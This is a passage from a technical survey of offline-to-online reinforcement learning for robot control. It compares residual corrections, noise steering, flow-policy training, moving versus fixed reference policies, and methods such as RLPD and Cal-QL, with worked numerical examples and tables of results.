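A residual policy corrects the generator's output directly:

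a = a_G + r, with a_G from G(·|s) and |r| ≤ Φ in every coordinate.

A residual policy can reach any action within Φ of an action the generator produces, including actions that aren't in the demonstrations. Φ is the same in every state, so where the demonstrators were consistent, the policy can choose actions entirely outside the range they demonstrated. For example, if their actions have a spread of 0.01, a policy with Φ = 0.05 can make a correction five times that size.

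*EXPO* (Dong, Li and colleagues, 2025) combines corrections with selection. For each of N samples from a diffusion policy, a small Gaussian network outputs a correction, and the robot executes whichever of the 2N original and corrected actions has the highest Q-value. This is close to BCQ with a diffusion policy in place of the VAE, but EXPO keeps the uncorrected samples as candidates and trains the correction network with a bonus for varied output, which helps exploration. Training continues during online practice, but the diffusion policy learns only by imitation.

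Dong, Li and colleagues use values of Φ from 0.05 to 0.7. For actions ranging from −1 to 1, 0.7 is a weak constraint. In the obstacle example, even Φ = 0.2 is enough to turn half of the generator's actions into collisions if the critic is wrong.

EXPO learned up to two to three times faster on average than earlier methods over 12 tasks in four domains. Dong, Li and colleagues found that this speed depended on using the highest-rated candidate in the Bellman target as well as for acting. Using it in the target brings back some of the overestimation that IQL's critic avoids. If 32 candidates are equally good and the critic's errors on them are independent with a standard deviation of 1, the highest-rated candidate is overrated by about 2.1 on average, and this error enters the target.

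### Steering and correcting together

Su, Westenbroek and colleagues (2026) argue in *RFS* that noise steering has difficulty with fine corrections because it can only produce variations of what the demonstrators did, while a precise task may require a small movement that none of them made. Residual policies, by contrast, can adjust a grasp but cannot switch to a different way of grasping. Two of the paper's four authors had also worked on DSRL.

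Residual flow steering trains one policy to output both the noise z and the correction r, so the action is a = G(s,z) + r. The tests covered six simulated tasks for a robot arm with a multi-fingered hand, using about 400 demonstrations per task. The table gives success rates in per cent, and ResiP is the residual method.

| Task | Generator alone | Correction only (ResiP) | Steering only (DSRL) | Both |
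|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grasping | 50 | 65 | 73 | 90 |
| Pick and place | 37 | 57 | 69 | 94 |
| Packing | 30 | 30 | 64 | 78 |
| Pushing, then grasping | 13 | 17 | 43 | 72 |
| Stacking | 6 | 67 | 14 | 95 |
| Pouring | 15 | 24 | 27 | 87 |
| Average | 25 | 43 | 48 | 86 |

The stacking results fit the criticism well, since steering barely improved on the generator while corrections raised success to 67%. Packing and pushing show the opposite pattern, as expected if these tasks need a change of strategy. But pouring also requires precision, and corrections alone did no better than steering on that task, so a lack of fine control cannot fully explain the results.

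Su and colleagues fine-tuned a policy on a physical arm and hand with 50 human corrections and no online practice. The success rate for grasping objects that were not in the training data was 30% before fine-tuning, 45% with corrections only, 48% with steering only and 74% with both. The critic had to evaluate the sum of the generator's action and the correction, because that is what the robot executes. When the critic received the correction alone, or the two parts separately, the success rate was zero.

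Wagenmaker and colleagues report a less favourable result for corrections. On two simulated tasks with a large pretrained model, neither ResiP nor a method that selects among samples improved performance much, while steering with DSRL raised success on one of the tasks from about 20% to nearly 100%. The model's actions contained up to 1,600 numbers, which makes it difficult to learn a correction for each number. DSRL chose only 32 noise values and repeated them across all 50 time steps of the action.

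### Distilling a flow policy while following the critic

FQL also starts from a generator, but its constraint is an explicit penalty, α times the squared distance between the one-step network's action μω(s,z) and the flow policy's action μθ(s,z). If the critic has slope g near the flow policy's action, its pull and the penalty balance at

μω(s,z) = μθ(s,z) + g/(2α).

The balance point is the same as in TD3+BC, except that the reference is a generated action, with a separate one for each noise vector. The policy can in principle reach any action, and its distance from the reference depends on both α and the critic's slope. In return, Park, Li and Levine get a policy that can follow the critic beyond the generator's outputs and needs only one network evaluation per action.

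The penalty is essential because nothing else ties the one-step network to the recordings. *Freeze, Don't Clone* (Islam, Obando-Ceron et al., 2026) removed the penalty during online fine-tuning, and success fell to zero.

Shon, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Multimodal One-step Flow Policy via Value-weighted Optimal Transport*, argue that maximising Q directly can still pull the one-step network towards overrated actions outside the data. Their method, OptiFlow, samples one set of actions from the flow policy and another from the one-step network. It weights each flow action in proportion to exp(Q/λ), then pairs the two sets so that the total distance between paired actions is small. The one-step network learns to imitate the flow actions paired with its own. Because this is weighted imitation of generated actions, the critic's values determine which actions the network copies but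 cannot push the policy beyond them. The method also avoids a problem with FQL's fixed noise pairing, which can make the one-step network average two distinct actions when it cannot reproduce the flow policy's exact mapping.

### Training the generator itself

*Q-learning with Adjoint Matching* (2026), or QAM, removes the division of labour and changes the flow policy's own network. Its target is

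π\*(a|s) = G(a|s) exp(Q(s,a)/λ) / Z(s),

which is AWAC's formula with the pretrained generator in place of the behaviour policy. Where AWAC reweights samples, QAM uses the critic's gradient. The difficulty, as *Q-Learning with Scalar Adjoint Matching* (2026) explains, is that the critic evaluates only the finished action, while training needs a direction for every intermediate step. Unlike FBRAC, QAM finds these directions without sending the gradient back through the network being trained.

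Dong, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Trust Region Q Adjoint Matching*, give the equations for QAM and a variant of it. One update works as follows:

1. Generate an action from noise with the current flow policy, adding a little fresh noise at each step, and keep the intermediate points x_t.
2. Compute the critic's gradient g₁ = ∇Q(s,a) at the finished action.
3. Carry it back through the frozen generator, whose network outputs the direction v_G, in steps of length h: g_(t−h) = g_t + h g_tᵀ∇(2v_G(x_t,t) − x_t/t).
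4. Train the new network to output v_G(x_t,t) + g_t(1−t)/(λt) at each intermediate point.

The last step is ordinary regression, as in flow matching. The exact target π\* gives no probability to actions that the generator never produces, and λ sets how far π\* is from the generator's distribution. But a neural network only approximates this target, and a large critic gradient directly affects its training.

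Dong, Lee and colleagues prove that if the critic is wrong by at most δ everywhere, the policy π\* differs by at most 2δ/λ nats from the one a perfect critic would give. They also warn that small critic errors can grow exponentially into large policy errors. They base this warning on a second upper bound, ½(e^(2δ/λ) − 1), on the difference in the probability of any set of actions. That difference can't exceed 1, but the bound does once δ/λ is above about 0.55, so the bound doesn't show that real errors grow exponentially.

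Their experiment is stronger evidence. On Robomimic's can-moving task, QAM's training loss rose above 10²⁰ even with a limit on gradient size, and success fell from over 80% to nearly zero. This happened in most of the settings they tried. Their own method, which adjusts λ to keep the KL divergence within a budget, stayed stable. Over 50 OGBench tasks with fixed data, it averaged 68% success, against 46% for the best earlier method.

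Two other methods from 2026 require less computation than QAM. Gong, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *QAMM*, train a policy that needs only two network evaluations per action, and report competitive results on ten simulated humanoid mazes. Blessing, Celik and Neumann (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning via Fixed-Point Flow Matching*, drop the backward pass. They take finished actions from the current policy, mix them with fresh noise and use the critic's gradient at the finished action to train each intermediate step. The method matched or beat the strongest alternatives across 50 offline-to-online tasks. They prove that this update leaves the optimal policy unchanged, but the proof does not guarantee that training will reach it.

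### Protection or ceiling

Dong, Lee and colleagues object to freezing the generator because the improvement then comes from an added component. They argue that residual methods give up some of the flow policy's flexibility and that noise steering cannot go beyond what the pretrained policy already generates. Wagenmaker and colleagues concede that a generator trained on very narrow data may offer too few options, and they know of no clear way to predict how much steering can improve a given policy.

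Selection also becomes harder as the number of action coordinates grows. Suppose each coordinate of the generator's actions independently follows a normal distribution, and a task needs every coordinate to be within half a standard deviation of its mean. With three coordinates, as on the drawer robot, 5.6% of samples qualify, and a batch of 32 includes at least one 84% of the time. With 19, as on the four-fingered hand, about one sample in 80 million qualifies. Steering and corrections avoid this search because a trained network proposes the action directly.

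Policies with frozen generators can still improve considerably online. Islam and colleagues froze IFQL's flow policy, discarded the offline data and continued to train only the critic. Performance kept rising, even when the original data were noisy or exploratory. Improvement stopped when they replaced the flow policy with a Gaussian, so the variety of the generator's outputs seems to matter more than their average quality. Similarly, Wagenmaker and colleagues found that DSRL reached about the same success rate on Robomimic whether the generator was trained on demonstrations from experienced, adequate or inexperienced operators. The inexperienced operators' data did lead to slower learning and slightly slower solutions.

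The limit can protect the robot or hold it back, depending on why the demonstrators acted alike. In a narrow hallway, they act alike because other actions would hit the wall, so a policy that cannot depart from their actions is safer. When stacking blocks, they may act alike out of habit, even though a slightly different movement would work better. The generator's actions have the same small spread in both cases, so the recordings alone are not enough to tell the cases apart. A residual policy can find the better stacking movement, but the same Φ would also let it hit the wall in the hallway.

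## What the policy is held close to

A frozen generator does not change during fine-tuning. In most other methods the reference policy does change, sometimes by design and sometimes only because new data have entered the buffer. Papers use the term "policy constraint" for all of these limits, although staying close to the original demonstrations is a very different requirement from staying close to a recent version of the policy.

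Li, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *PROTO*, sort fine-tuning methods by their reference, and their own method uses the latest version of the policy itself. So does proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard algorithm for learning online. There are four main choices:

| Reference | Example | What the limit restricts |
|---|---|---|
| Original dataset | SPOT | Departure from the recorded actions, however much the robot learns |
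| Growing buffer | AWAC, IQL | Departure from everything recorded so far, including the robot's own attempts |
| Frozen pretrained policy | DSRL | Departure from the result of pretraining, including its mistakes |
| Recent version of the policy | PROTO, PPO | Change per update |

The formula alone doesn't always identify the reference. Before the robot goes online, the action in TD3+BC's penalty comes from the original dataset. Once the robot's own transitions enter the buffer, the same code penalises distance from a mixture of old and new behaviour. The method of Blessing and colleagues needs only a pretrained flow network for its reference, not the dataset. But they keep training that network as the data grow, so in their experiments the reference also changes with the buffer.

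Hu, Ma and colleagues (2023), in *Iteratively Refined Behavior Regularization for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, tested how much the reference policy matters on four D4RL locomotion datasets. They cloned separate policies from the best, middle and worst 5% of trajectories, then trained TD3 with a penalty on the distance to one of these clones. Training with the best clone beat training with the worst on every dataset. Each trained policy performed at least about as well as its own reference, so a poor reference still allowed improvement.

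### How small steps add up

Suppose that each update uses AWAC's exponential weights, but with the previous version of the policy as the reference:

π_(k+1)(a|s) ∝ π_k(a|s) exp(A(s,a)/λ),

where ∝ means "equal up to the factor that makes the probabilities sum to 1". If the critic stays fixed, so that A does not change, applying this rule k times from πβ gives

π_k(a|s) ∝ πβ(a|s) exp(kA(s,a)/λ).

So k updates at temperature λ have the same result as one update at λ/k. AWAC would behave this way if the robot replaced the whole buffer with fresh attempts after each round. The table reuses the example of three recorded actions with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and advantages −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5, now with λ = 2 throughout.

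| Updates | Equivalent single λ | Policy | D_KL from previous version, nats | D_KL from original data, nats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.44, 0.36, 0.20 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.28, 0.38, 0.34 | 0.08 | 0.30 |
| 3 | 0.67 | 0.15, 0.34, 0.51 | 0.07 | 0.66 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.07, 0.27, 0.66 | 0.05 | 1.06 |

Every update would satisfy a divergence budget of 0.1 nats, yet after four updates the policy is 1.06 nats from the data. That is about four times the sum of the individual updates' divergences, because KL divergences are not additive across updates. After ten updates the divergence is 2.18 nats, close to the maximum of 2.30. Using a recent version of the policy as the reference therefore limits how much the policy changes per update, but not how far it moves from the data in total.

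An action with zero probability in the original data stays at zero, because each update multiplies the old probability by a positive number. Hu and colleagues prove this for exact updates and show that, when the policy is a table, repeated updates approach the best policy within the support of the data. BEAR was meant to impose this kind of limit.

In practice the critic changes between updates, so the exponent contains the sum of its successive estimates, which is k times their average. *Leverage the Average* (Vieillard, Kozuno and colleagues, 2020) shows that KL regularisation implicitly performs this averaging. Averaging reduces errors that vary randomly from one critic to the next, but it doesn't correct the value of an action that every critic overestimates because no one has tried it.

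A moving reference gives the critic time to correct its rating of such an action. Suppose the policy takes the action with a probability of 0.1%, and the critic wrongly rates it 6 above all the others. At λ = 2, its probability rises to 2% after one update, 29% after two and 89% after three. With 100 decisions in that state after the first update, the robot would try the action about twice, and the critic could learn from the results before the next update. A single update at λ = 0.67 would raise the probability straight to 89%. With a fixed reference at λ = 2, it would stay at 2%, which is safer if the critic is wrong but means the robot rarely takes the best action if the critic is right. The moving reference protects against the critic's errors only if the robot collects new data, and the critic learns from them, between updates.

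### A reference that follows the policy

Li and colleagues begin with the pretrained policy π₀ and repeatedly solve

π_(k+1) = the policy that maximises E[Q(s,a) − α log(π(a|s)/π_k(a|s))].

The average of the logarithm is D_KL(π‖π_k), so this is an explicit penalty. On some tasks, they also subtract the same kind of term in the critic's target. To make the reference change more slowly, they replace π_k with a running average of the policy's parameters. Each update moves this average 0.5% of the way towards the current policy on locomotion tasks, and 0.005% on maze and hand tasks. The pretrained parameters therefore make up half of the average after about 140 updates on locomotion tasks and 14,000 on maze and hand tasks. The penalty weight α also falls linearly, reaching zero after about 1.1 million online steps.

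Li and colleagues separated the effects of the moving reference and the falling weight by testing a version called Frozen, which keeps π₀ as the reference but reduces α in the same way. PROTO did better overall than Frozen across 16 D4RL tasks. In the mazes, PROTO's success rate was similar to the other methods', but the simulated robot reached the goal in fewer steps. Frozen matched or beat IQL, so the falling weight probably explains part of PROTO's advantage over older methods.

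Li and colleagues attribute the difference to the region where the critic must be accurate. Reaching a distant policy from a fixed reference requires allowing a large region around the reference, including many actions that the critic may overrate. A moving reference can reach the same policy through a series of small regions. In the three-action example, the fixed reference needs a budget of 1.06 nats and the moving one needs 0.08. But in this calculation both reach the same policy if the critic never changes, so the smaller regions help only because the critic can improve along the way.

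They also report that policies that ended further from π₀ earned higher returns. This correlation is weak evidence for looser limits, because any policy that improves on a poor start has to move away from it. Performance improved further when they made the reference move faster and α fall sooner, which is stronger evidence.

Their theoretical argument is less secure. They give a bound on the policy's shortfall that depends on the critic's average error over all updates, and expect this average to approach zero by the law of large numbers. That requires the errors to cancel, but overestimates of untried actions all have the same sign until the robot tries those actions. The bound also goes to zero only if the starting policy gives every action some probability. A Gaussian policy does so in principle, but Hu and colleagues' result implies that a pretrained policy that never takes the best action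 cannot learn to take it through exact updates.

### Clipping, and a test before the reference moves

PPO limits the ratio of the new probability to the old one instead of computing a divergence. With ρ = π(a|s)/π_k(a|s), the actor maximises

E[min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1−κ, 1+κ)A)], with a from π_k,

where clip(ρ, 1−κ, 1+κ) replaces any ratio outside the range with the nearest end of it. For an action with a positive advantage, the objective stops rising once ρ exceeds 1+κ, so the actor gains nothing by making the action still more likely. With κ = 0.2, an action that starts at 10% can gain up to 12% in the first round and, if the critic continues to favour it, reach 89% after twelve. Clipping is also a soft limit, because an update for one state can change the network's output in another and push the ratio there out of range.

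Lei, He and colleagues (2024), in *Uni-O4*, use this objective both offline and online. Their procedure is as follows:

1. Clone several policies from the data, with a bonus for disagreement so that together they cover more of the recorded behaviour.
2. Train IQL's critic and a model that predicts the next state.
3. Improve each policy with the clipped objective, using its last accepted version as π_k.
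4. From time to time, simulate a few steps of the new policy with the model and add up the critic's values along the way. If the total is higher than for π_k, the new policy becomes the reference. Otherwise the old reference stays.
5. Choose one policy and continue with ordinary PPO on the robot, without any penalty towards the old data.

Step 4 is necessary because offline errors can accumulate whenever the reference moves. A fixed reference would force the policy to stay close to the cloned behaviour. On D4RL's nine locomotion datasets, Uni-O4 scored 816 in total before any online training, compared with 692 for IQL. BPPO, an earlier method that uses real trials to decide when to move the reference, scored 751. Uni-O4 and BPPO also clone the data differently, so the simulated test alone may not explain the gap between them.

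One weakness of the test is that it relies on the same critic that trained the actor. If the critic overestimates an action's value, the actor will move towards that action and the change may pass the test. Lei and colleagues attribute most of the test's error to the state model, but their argument assumes that IQL's values are close to the best achievable within the data.

This problem shrinks in the online stage because PPO learns from attempts by π_k itself. The reference is then the same policy that collected the data, and the actor learns only from actions the robot has just tried. The drawback is that PPO doesn't reuse old attempts, and each attempt takes time on a physical robot.

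### Adding a fixed anchor

Hu and colleagues found that a moving reference alone often failed on a fixed dataset. They suspect that a network completes only part of each exact update, and that the resulting errors grow with each round. To fix this, they added a second penalty that holds the policy close to the data.

*Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback* (2024), which deals with language models, gives a formula for such a pair of penalties.

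 If a share c of the total penalty λ applies to the original data and the rest to the latest version, the solution in that paper becomes

π_(k+1)(a|s) ∝ πβ(a|s)^c π_k(a|s)^(1−c) exp(A(s,a)/λ).

With a fixed critic, repeated updates now converge to the policy that a single update from πβ would give at temperature cλ, instead of drifting without limit. In the three-action example with λ = 2 and c = 1/4, this limit is the policy for λ = 0.5, which is 1.06 nats from the data. Without the anchor, four updates reach the same policy and later updates go past it. The fixed part of the penalty therefore determines the limit, which the policy approaches at a speed set by the moving part.

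### A buffer that fills with the robot's own attempts

In AWAC, Nair and colleagues define πβ as the mixture of all policies that have produced the data so far, offline and online. As the buffer fills with the policy's own actions, πβ moves closer to the policy, so the policy can move further from the original recordings even though λ stays the same.

In the three-action example, one update at λ = 2 leaves the policy 0.07 nats from the original data. A second update keeps it there if the buffer and the critic don't change. If new attempts make up half the buffer, the second update increases the distance to 0.17 nats, and if they replace the whole buffer, to 0.30.

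The limit loosens faster when the original dataset is small. In the drawer task, which began with 510 recorded attempts, the robot needs about 510 more to fill half the buffer. With a million recorded transitions, 10,000 new ones make up only 1% of the data, so AWAC stays close to the recordings for much longer. Adding old recordings to the buffer therefore tightens the limit even if its setting stays the same. PROTO's reference doesn't depend on the buffer in this way, and Li and colleagues found that three ways of combining old and new data made little difference to PROTO's results.

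The variety of data in a growing buffer also depends on the attempts that fill it. In *Offline-Boosted Actor-Critic*, Luo, Ji and colleagues (2024) trained unconstrained SAC on three simulated robots and IQL on the same growing buffer. IQL sometimes learned the better policy, although it collected no data itself. When it did collect its own data, it stopped improving early. Their method therefore uses the best policy supported by the buffer as a reference only in states where that policy's estimated value is higher than the current policy's. In other states, the actor is updated using its critic without this constraint.

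Kong, Wu and colleagues, in *Efficient and Stable Offline-to-online Reinforcement Learning via Continual Policy Revitalization*, argue that a fixed reference can hold the robot to a poor pretrained policy, while using a recent version of the policy as the reference allows it to forget useful behaviour gradually. They store every past policy, take a candidate action from each and use the critic to choose among them. This mixture of policies is their intended reference, but for efficiency they use a TD3+BC-style penalty on the distance to actions in the online buffer, so in practice the reference is again a growing buffer.

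### When the original recordings are gone

All these buffers change gradually if they keep the original recordings. Engineers may have to delete the recordings after pretraining because of storage costs, privacy rules or licences, and the same imitation loss then has an entirely different target.

Islam and colleagues studied this case on 35 OGBench tasks, five in each of seven domains. They pretrained each agent for a million updates, discarded the offline data and then trained it online for a million steps, with three runs per task. They tested IFQL, which selects among samples from a flow policy, FQL, which trains a separate network with a penalty towards a flow policy, and QC, which selects among sampled sequences of five actions. In one version, they kept training the flow policy to imitate the data in the buffer, which now came only from online training. In the other, they froze the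 flow policy and kept training everything else.

Continued imitation caused performance to collapse. Freezing the flow policy prevented the collapse in all three methods and often brought performance close to that of agents that had kept the recordings. The gain was largest for IFQL. The same pattern appeared on two Robomimic tasks with demonstrations from six people of varying skill.

Refitting can quickly narrow a policy that selects among samples. Choosing the best of 32 samples gives a divergence of at most 2.50 nats from the generator. If the generator then learns to imitate the selected actions perfectly and the critic's ranking stays the same, choosing the best of 32 new samples is equivalent to choosing the best of 32² = 1,024 original ones. The limit on divergence from the original generator rises to 5.93 nats, and after another refit to 9.40. Each refit moves the reference, as in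 the three-action example, and the generator narrows just as fast when the critic ranks actions badly.

PROTO also updates its reference to follow the policy, but it does so by copying the policy's parameters, and the original recordings remain available for training. A copy keeps what the network learned about states the robot hasn't revisited, while refitting a network to a few thousand similar transitions can erase that knowledge.

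### Changing the strength and the stopping time

Islam and colleagues varied the weight of the imitation loss from 0.1 to 10 times its default, and IFQL and FQL collapsed at every setting. For IFQL, this result follows partly from the training setup. Its flow network is trained only on this loss, and the optimiser, Adam, divides each gradient by its recent size, so multiplying the loss by a constant hardly changes the updates.

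Stopping the imitation at different times is more informative. The table gives final success rates after a million online steps.

| Imitation stops after | Two-cube task | Ant football |
|---|---|---|
| 0 steps | 0.85 | 0.71 |
| 200,000 | 0.71 | 0.49 |
| 500,000 | 0.53 | 0.50 |
| 800,000 | 0.61 | 0.51 |
| Never | 0.40 | 0.19 |

Freezing immediately worked best on both tasks, and even stopping late recovered about half of the loss. With three runs per task, the rise between 500,000 and 800,000 steps may be noise. The size of the collapse is also uncertain, because the paper doesn't name the method behind these figures and elsewhere reports a success rate of zero for FQL with continued imitation on the same two tasks.

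Continued imitation hurts performance partly because the buffer holds so little data at first. When Islam and colleagues filled it with 25,000 transitions from the pretrained policy before fine-tuning, continued imitation no longer left performance near zero, though freezing still worked much better.

### From similar actions to a weak critic

Islam and colleagues propose an explanation that begins with forgetting. Within the first 100,000 online steps, the flow policy's error on held-out recordings rose sharply. Its internal features came to vary along fewer dimensions, and its actions became more alike, both across states and across repeated samples in one state. The robot then covered less of its environment. In the two-cube task, it moved less over five steps, making small movements around the same place instead of wide ones.

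The critic's features also lost dimensions, and the gap shrank between the values it assigned to actions from the best 20% and the worst 20% of recorded trajectories. Islam and colleagues argue that the critic failed because its data lacked variety, since imitation affects the critic only through the data the actor collects. That premise holds for standard IFQL, which trains its critic without sampling actions from the policy. In FQL, however, the actor also supplies the next action in the Bellman target, so a damaged flow policy can harm the critic directly. The measurements fit the proposed explanation, but no experiment trained the failing agent's critic on the frozen agent's more varied data, which would have tested whether the lack of variety caused the critic to fail.

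Several controls narrow down the cause. Resetting Adam's stored statistics at the start of online fine-tuning did not fix any of the six failing combinations of method and task. IFQL still improved with an ordinary critic in place of its own. A frozen diffusion policy also worked, but a frozen Gaussian policy did not.

ReBRAC, whose policy has a single peak, collapsed with or without its imitation penalty. Islam and colleagues take this as further evidence that freezing requires an expressive policy. The comparison is not quite fair, because removing ReBRAC's penalty leaves it with no reference, whereas a frozen flow policy still serves as one. PROTO's Frozen variant shows that a simple policy with a fixed reference can improve online when the original data are still available.

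The clearest evidence comes from FQL. With the flow policy frozen and a penalty for diverging from it, success was 98% on the two-cube task and 30% on ant football, although the second figure varied widely between runs. Success on both tasks was zero when the flow policy continued to imitate online data under the same penalty, and also when the flow policy was frozen but the penalty was removed. Both the penalty and its target therefore matter, and adjusting the penalty's weight cannot restore behaviour that the reference policy has lost.

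These experiments took place in simulation, and the robot and its surroundings behaved the same way during pretraining and practice. Islam and colleagues expect that a large change in the dynamics could require the frozen policy to adapt. For example, if a new gripper needs an approach angle that the generator never produces, the critic has no useful action to select.

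## What happens when the limit is too tight, too loose or absent

A limit that suited the robot during pretraining can become too tight when the robot changes. *Adversarial Fine-Tuning in Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning for Robust Robot Control* (Ayabe, Kera and Kawamoto, 2025) studies actuator faults, where a motor does something other than what the policy commands. Suppose a worn motor delivers only 70% of the commanded velocity. If the recordings show that a velocity of 0.5 opens the drawer, the policy now has to command about 0.71. A hard limit of 0.1 around the recorded action lets it command at most 0.6, so the arm moves at no more than 0.42, however long the policy practices under that limit.

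Ayabe and colleagues state in a lemma that if compensating for a fault takes actions further than ε from πβ, a method that enforces D(π, πβ) ≤ ε can't be expected to learn those actions from fault-free data. The lemma follows almost directly from the definition of the limit. To address the problem, they pretrain policies for simulated legged robots with TD3+BC, then fine-tune them online without its imitation penalty while deliberately disturbing the joint commands. The resulting policies coped with faults better than policies trained only offline and learned faster than policies trained from scratch.

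### Stability and plasticity

On a healthy robot, the effect of loosening or removing a limit is less obvious. *The Three Regimes of Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* proposes a way to measure both sides of the trade-off. Let J(π) be a policy's average return, scaled so that 1 is roughly expert performance or complete success. Let J\* be the return of the pretrained policy or the average return of the recordings, whichever is higher. Over a run that produces policies π₀, π₁, …, π_N,

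stability = lowest J(πₙ) − J\*

plasticity = highest J(πₙ) − lowest J(πₙ)

improvement = stability + plasticity = highest J(πₙ) − J\*.

If the pretrained policy scores 0.6, the recordings average 0.4, and performance falls to 0.3 before peaking at 0.9, then stability is −0.3, plasticity is 0.6 and improvement is 0.3. The definitions don't depend on whether the peak comes before or after the low point, so a policy that starts at 0.8 and permanently collapses to zero has a plasticity of 0.8 and an improvement of zero, the same improvement as a policy that never changes.

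The study combined 21 D4RL datasets and tasks with three pretraining methods, which gave 63 settings, and ran each with ten random seeds for 500,000 online steps. The pretraining methods were ReBRAC, behaviour cloning and Cal-QL, a variant of CQL. The study then compared six ways of continuing:

- plain fine-tuning on new data only, with SAC or TD3
- a warm-up, in which the pretrained policy collects 5,000 steps before any update
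- offline regularisation, which keeps the penalties used in pretraining
- old data, which fill half of every batch
- old data with new networks, which discards everything the networks learned in pretraining
- offline regularisation together with old data.

The prediction is that fine-tuning should preserve whichever is better, the pretrained policy or the data. If the policy is better, a warm-up or regularisation should beat replaying old data. If the data are better, replay should win, and if the two are about equal, neither approach should win. This prediction was correct in 45 of the 63 settings, and the opposite happened in three. Always predicting the more frequent winner would have been correct in 27. The study required a difference of 0.05 to count the policy or the data as better. With a margin of 0.1, the number of correct predictions drops to 37.

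The table gives average results after 500,000 steps for the 32 settings where the pretrained policy was better than its data and the 23 where it was worse.

| Method | Stability, policy better | Improvement, policy better | Stability, data better | Improvement, data better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | −0.399 | 0.433 | −0.692 | −0.217 |
| Warm-up | −0.394 | 0.471 | −0.677 | −0.182 |
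| Offline regularisation | −0.199 | 0.319 | −0.650 | −0.388 |
| Old data | −0.376 | 0.421 | −0.674 | 0.023 |
| Old data, new networks | −0.615 | 0.396 | −0.769 | 0.101 |
| Regularisation and old data | −0.124 | 0.270 | −0.614 | −0.174 |

Where the policy was better than its data, regularisation halved the worst fall in performance but achieved only about two-thirds as much improvement as a warm-up. The warm-up outperformed regularisation in 27 of the 32 settings. In the other five, the pretrained policy was already close to optimal.

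With better data, the ranking reversed. Regularisation without old data gave the worst result, and starting again with new networks and old data gave the best. The stability figures in these settings are hard to interpret as drops in performance during fine-tuning. On the ball-carrying task, for example, every recorded attempt succeeds but the Cal-QL policy succeeds 1% of the time, so its stability is already −0.99 before online fine-tuning begins.

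A pretrained policy can perform better or worse than the recordings it was trained on, depending on the algorithm. On one kitchen dataset the recordings average 0.59, while Cal-QL's policy scores 0.76 and ReBRAC's scores 0.13. An engineer therefore has to run the pretrained policy to find out which is better. The critic's values are a poor substitute for this test. In the study, classifying settings by those values instead of measured returns gave 32 correct predictions and 19 that were the opposite of the actual outcome.

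The length of practice also matters, because the case for loosening the limit comes mostly from the later steps. On a robot that completes 400 steps a minute, 500,000 steps take about 21 hours and 50,000 about two. After 50,000 steps, where the policy was better than its data, regularisation with old data, the most tightly restricted method, had a stability of −0.072 and an improvement of 0.132, against −0.328 and 0.173 for the warm-up. Over two hours of practice, its performance therefore fell by about 0.26 less than the warm-up's, and its improvement was 0.04 smaller.

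### What the regularisation restricted

These results are limited evidence about policy constraints because "offline regularisation" covers two different things. For agents pretrained with Cal-QL, it means a penalty that lowers the critic's values for unrecorded actions, with no distance penalty on the actor. For the other agents, it means ReBRAC's penalties on both actor and critic. The averages combine the two, so they can't show how much of the lost improvement comes from keeping the policy close to the recorded actions.

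ReBRAC's penalty also depends on the batch, because it measures how far the policy departs from the actions in the batch. Those actions all come from the robot's own practice unless half the batch is old data. The study kept the penalties at their pretraining strength throughout, so it did not test a limit that loosens as the robot learns.

### RLPD: old data without a constraint

A more direct test is to remove the actor constraint and see whether learning still works. *Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning with Offline Data* (Ball, Smith and colleagues, 2023) does this with RLPD (reinforcement learning with prior data), which skips pretraining and starts with random networks. The actor maximises the critic's value plus SAC's usual bonus for varied actions, with no penalty for diverging from the recorded data. RLPD keeps the recordings in their own buffer and draws half of every batch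 from it, so a batch of 256 contains 128 new transitions. If a million recorded transitions and 10,000 new ones shared a single buffer, the same batch would contain only two or three new ones.

Since the actor is free to choose overrated actions, RLPD limits how far the critic can overrate them. The critic's last layer computes Q = w·h, where h is a list of features and w a list of weights. Layer normalisation gives the features a fixed length, which can be taken as 1, and the step after it sets negative features to zero, which can only shorten them. Therefore

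|Q(s,a)| ≤ ‖w‖

for every action, recorded or not. This prevents estimates from growing without limit, but it leaves room for ordinary errors. In the drawer task values go down to −100, so ‖w‖ must be at least 100, and the same bound would allow an estimate of +100. It would not have ruled out the −10 that the critic wrongly gave the sideways sweep. RLPD also trains ten critics and updates them several times per step, which helps it learn from each new transition quickly.

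RLPD matched or beat the best earlier method on 21 simulated tasks, and scored 2.5 times as high as that method on the door task. It solved all six D4RL mazes in less than a third of the steps earlier methods needed. These results depend heavily on the critic. When Ball and colleagues reduced the data for the simulated hand to 22 human demonstrations, RLPD still beat earlier work, but without layer normalisation in the critic it made no progress on any of the three hand tasks.

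*SERL* (2024), a software package for training physical robots, builds on RLPD because it learns efficiently, accepts prior data easily and is simple to debug. RLPD starts slowly, however, because a robot with random networks has to fail many times before it learns anything. "Old data, new networks" in the table is close to RLPD. Where the pretrained policy was good, that method ended only slightly behind plain fine-tuning, but after 50,000 steps its improvement was still −0.034, while every other method's was above 0.12.

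### Cal-QL: a critic that is too low

Overrated actions are one cause of an initial drop. Nakamoto, Zhai and colleagues (2023), in *Cal-QL*, found another in a critic that rates everything too low. CQL adds this penalty to the critic's loss:

α(E[Q(s,a)] with a from π − E[Q(s,a)] with a from the data).

This protects a policy trained on fixed data, but it can also push values far below any return the robot would really get.

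Suppose the policy's usual forward movement has a true value of −30, but the critic estimates it at −60. Once online, the robot tries a clumsy push with a true value of −45. The critic quickly learns this value from the new data, so the push appears 15 better than the forward movement. The actor switches to the push, and performance falls until the critic also corrects its estimate of the forward movement. In an image-based pick-and-place task, Nakamoto and colleagues saw CQL's performance recover while its value estimates rose to their true range. TD3+BC, IQL and AWAC began at about the same level as CQL but improved slowly.

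Cal-QL changes one term of the penalty. It replaces Q(s,a) for the policy's actions with

max(Q(s,a), V_β(s)),

where V_β(s) is the value of the recorded behaviour, usually estimated from recorded returns. When Q falls below V_β, the penalty stops pushing it down. If recorded attempts from this state average −40, the forward movement should keep a value of about −40 or more, and the clumsy push at −45 no longer looks better. A movement worth −35 still could. The floor therefore protects the policy from falling below the level of the recordings, but not from falling below its own starting level.

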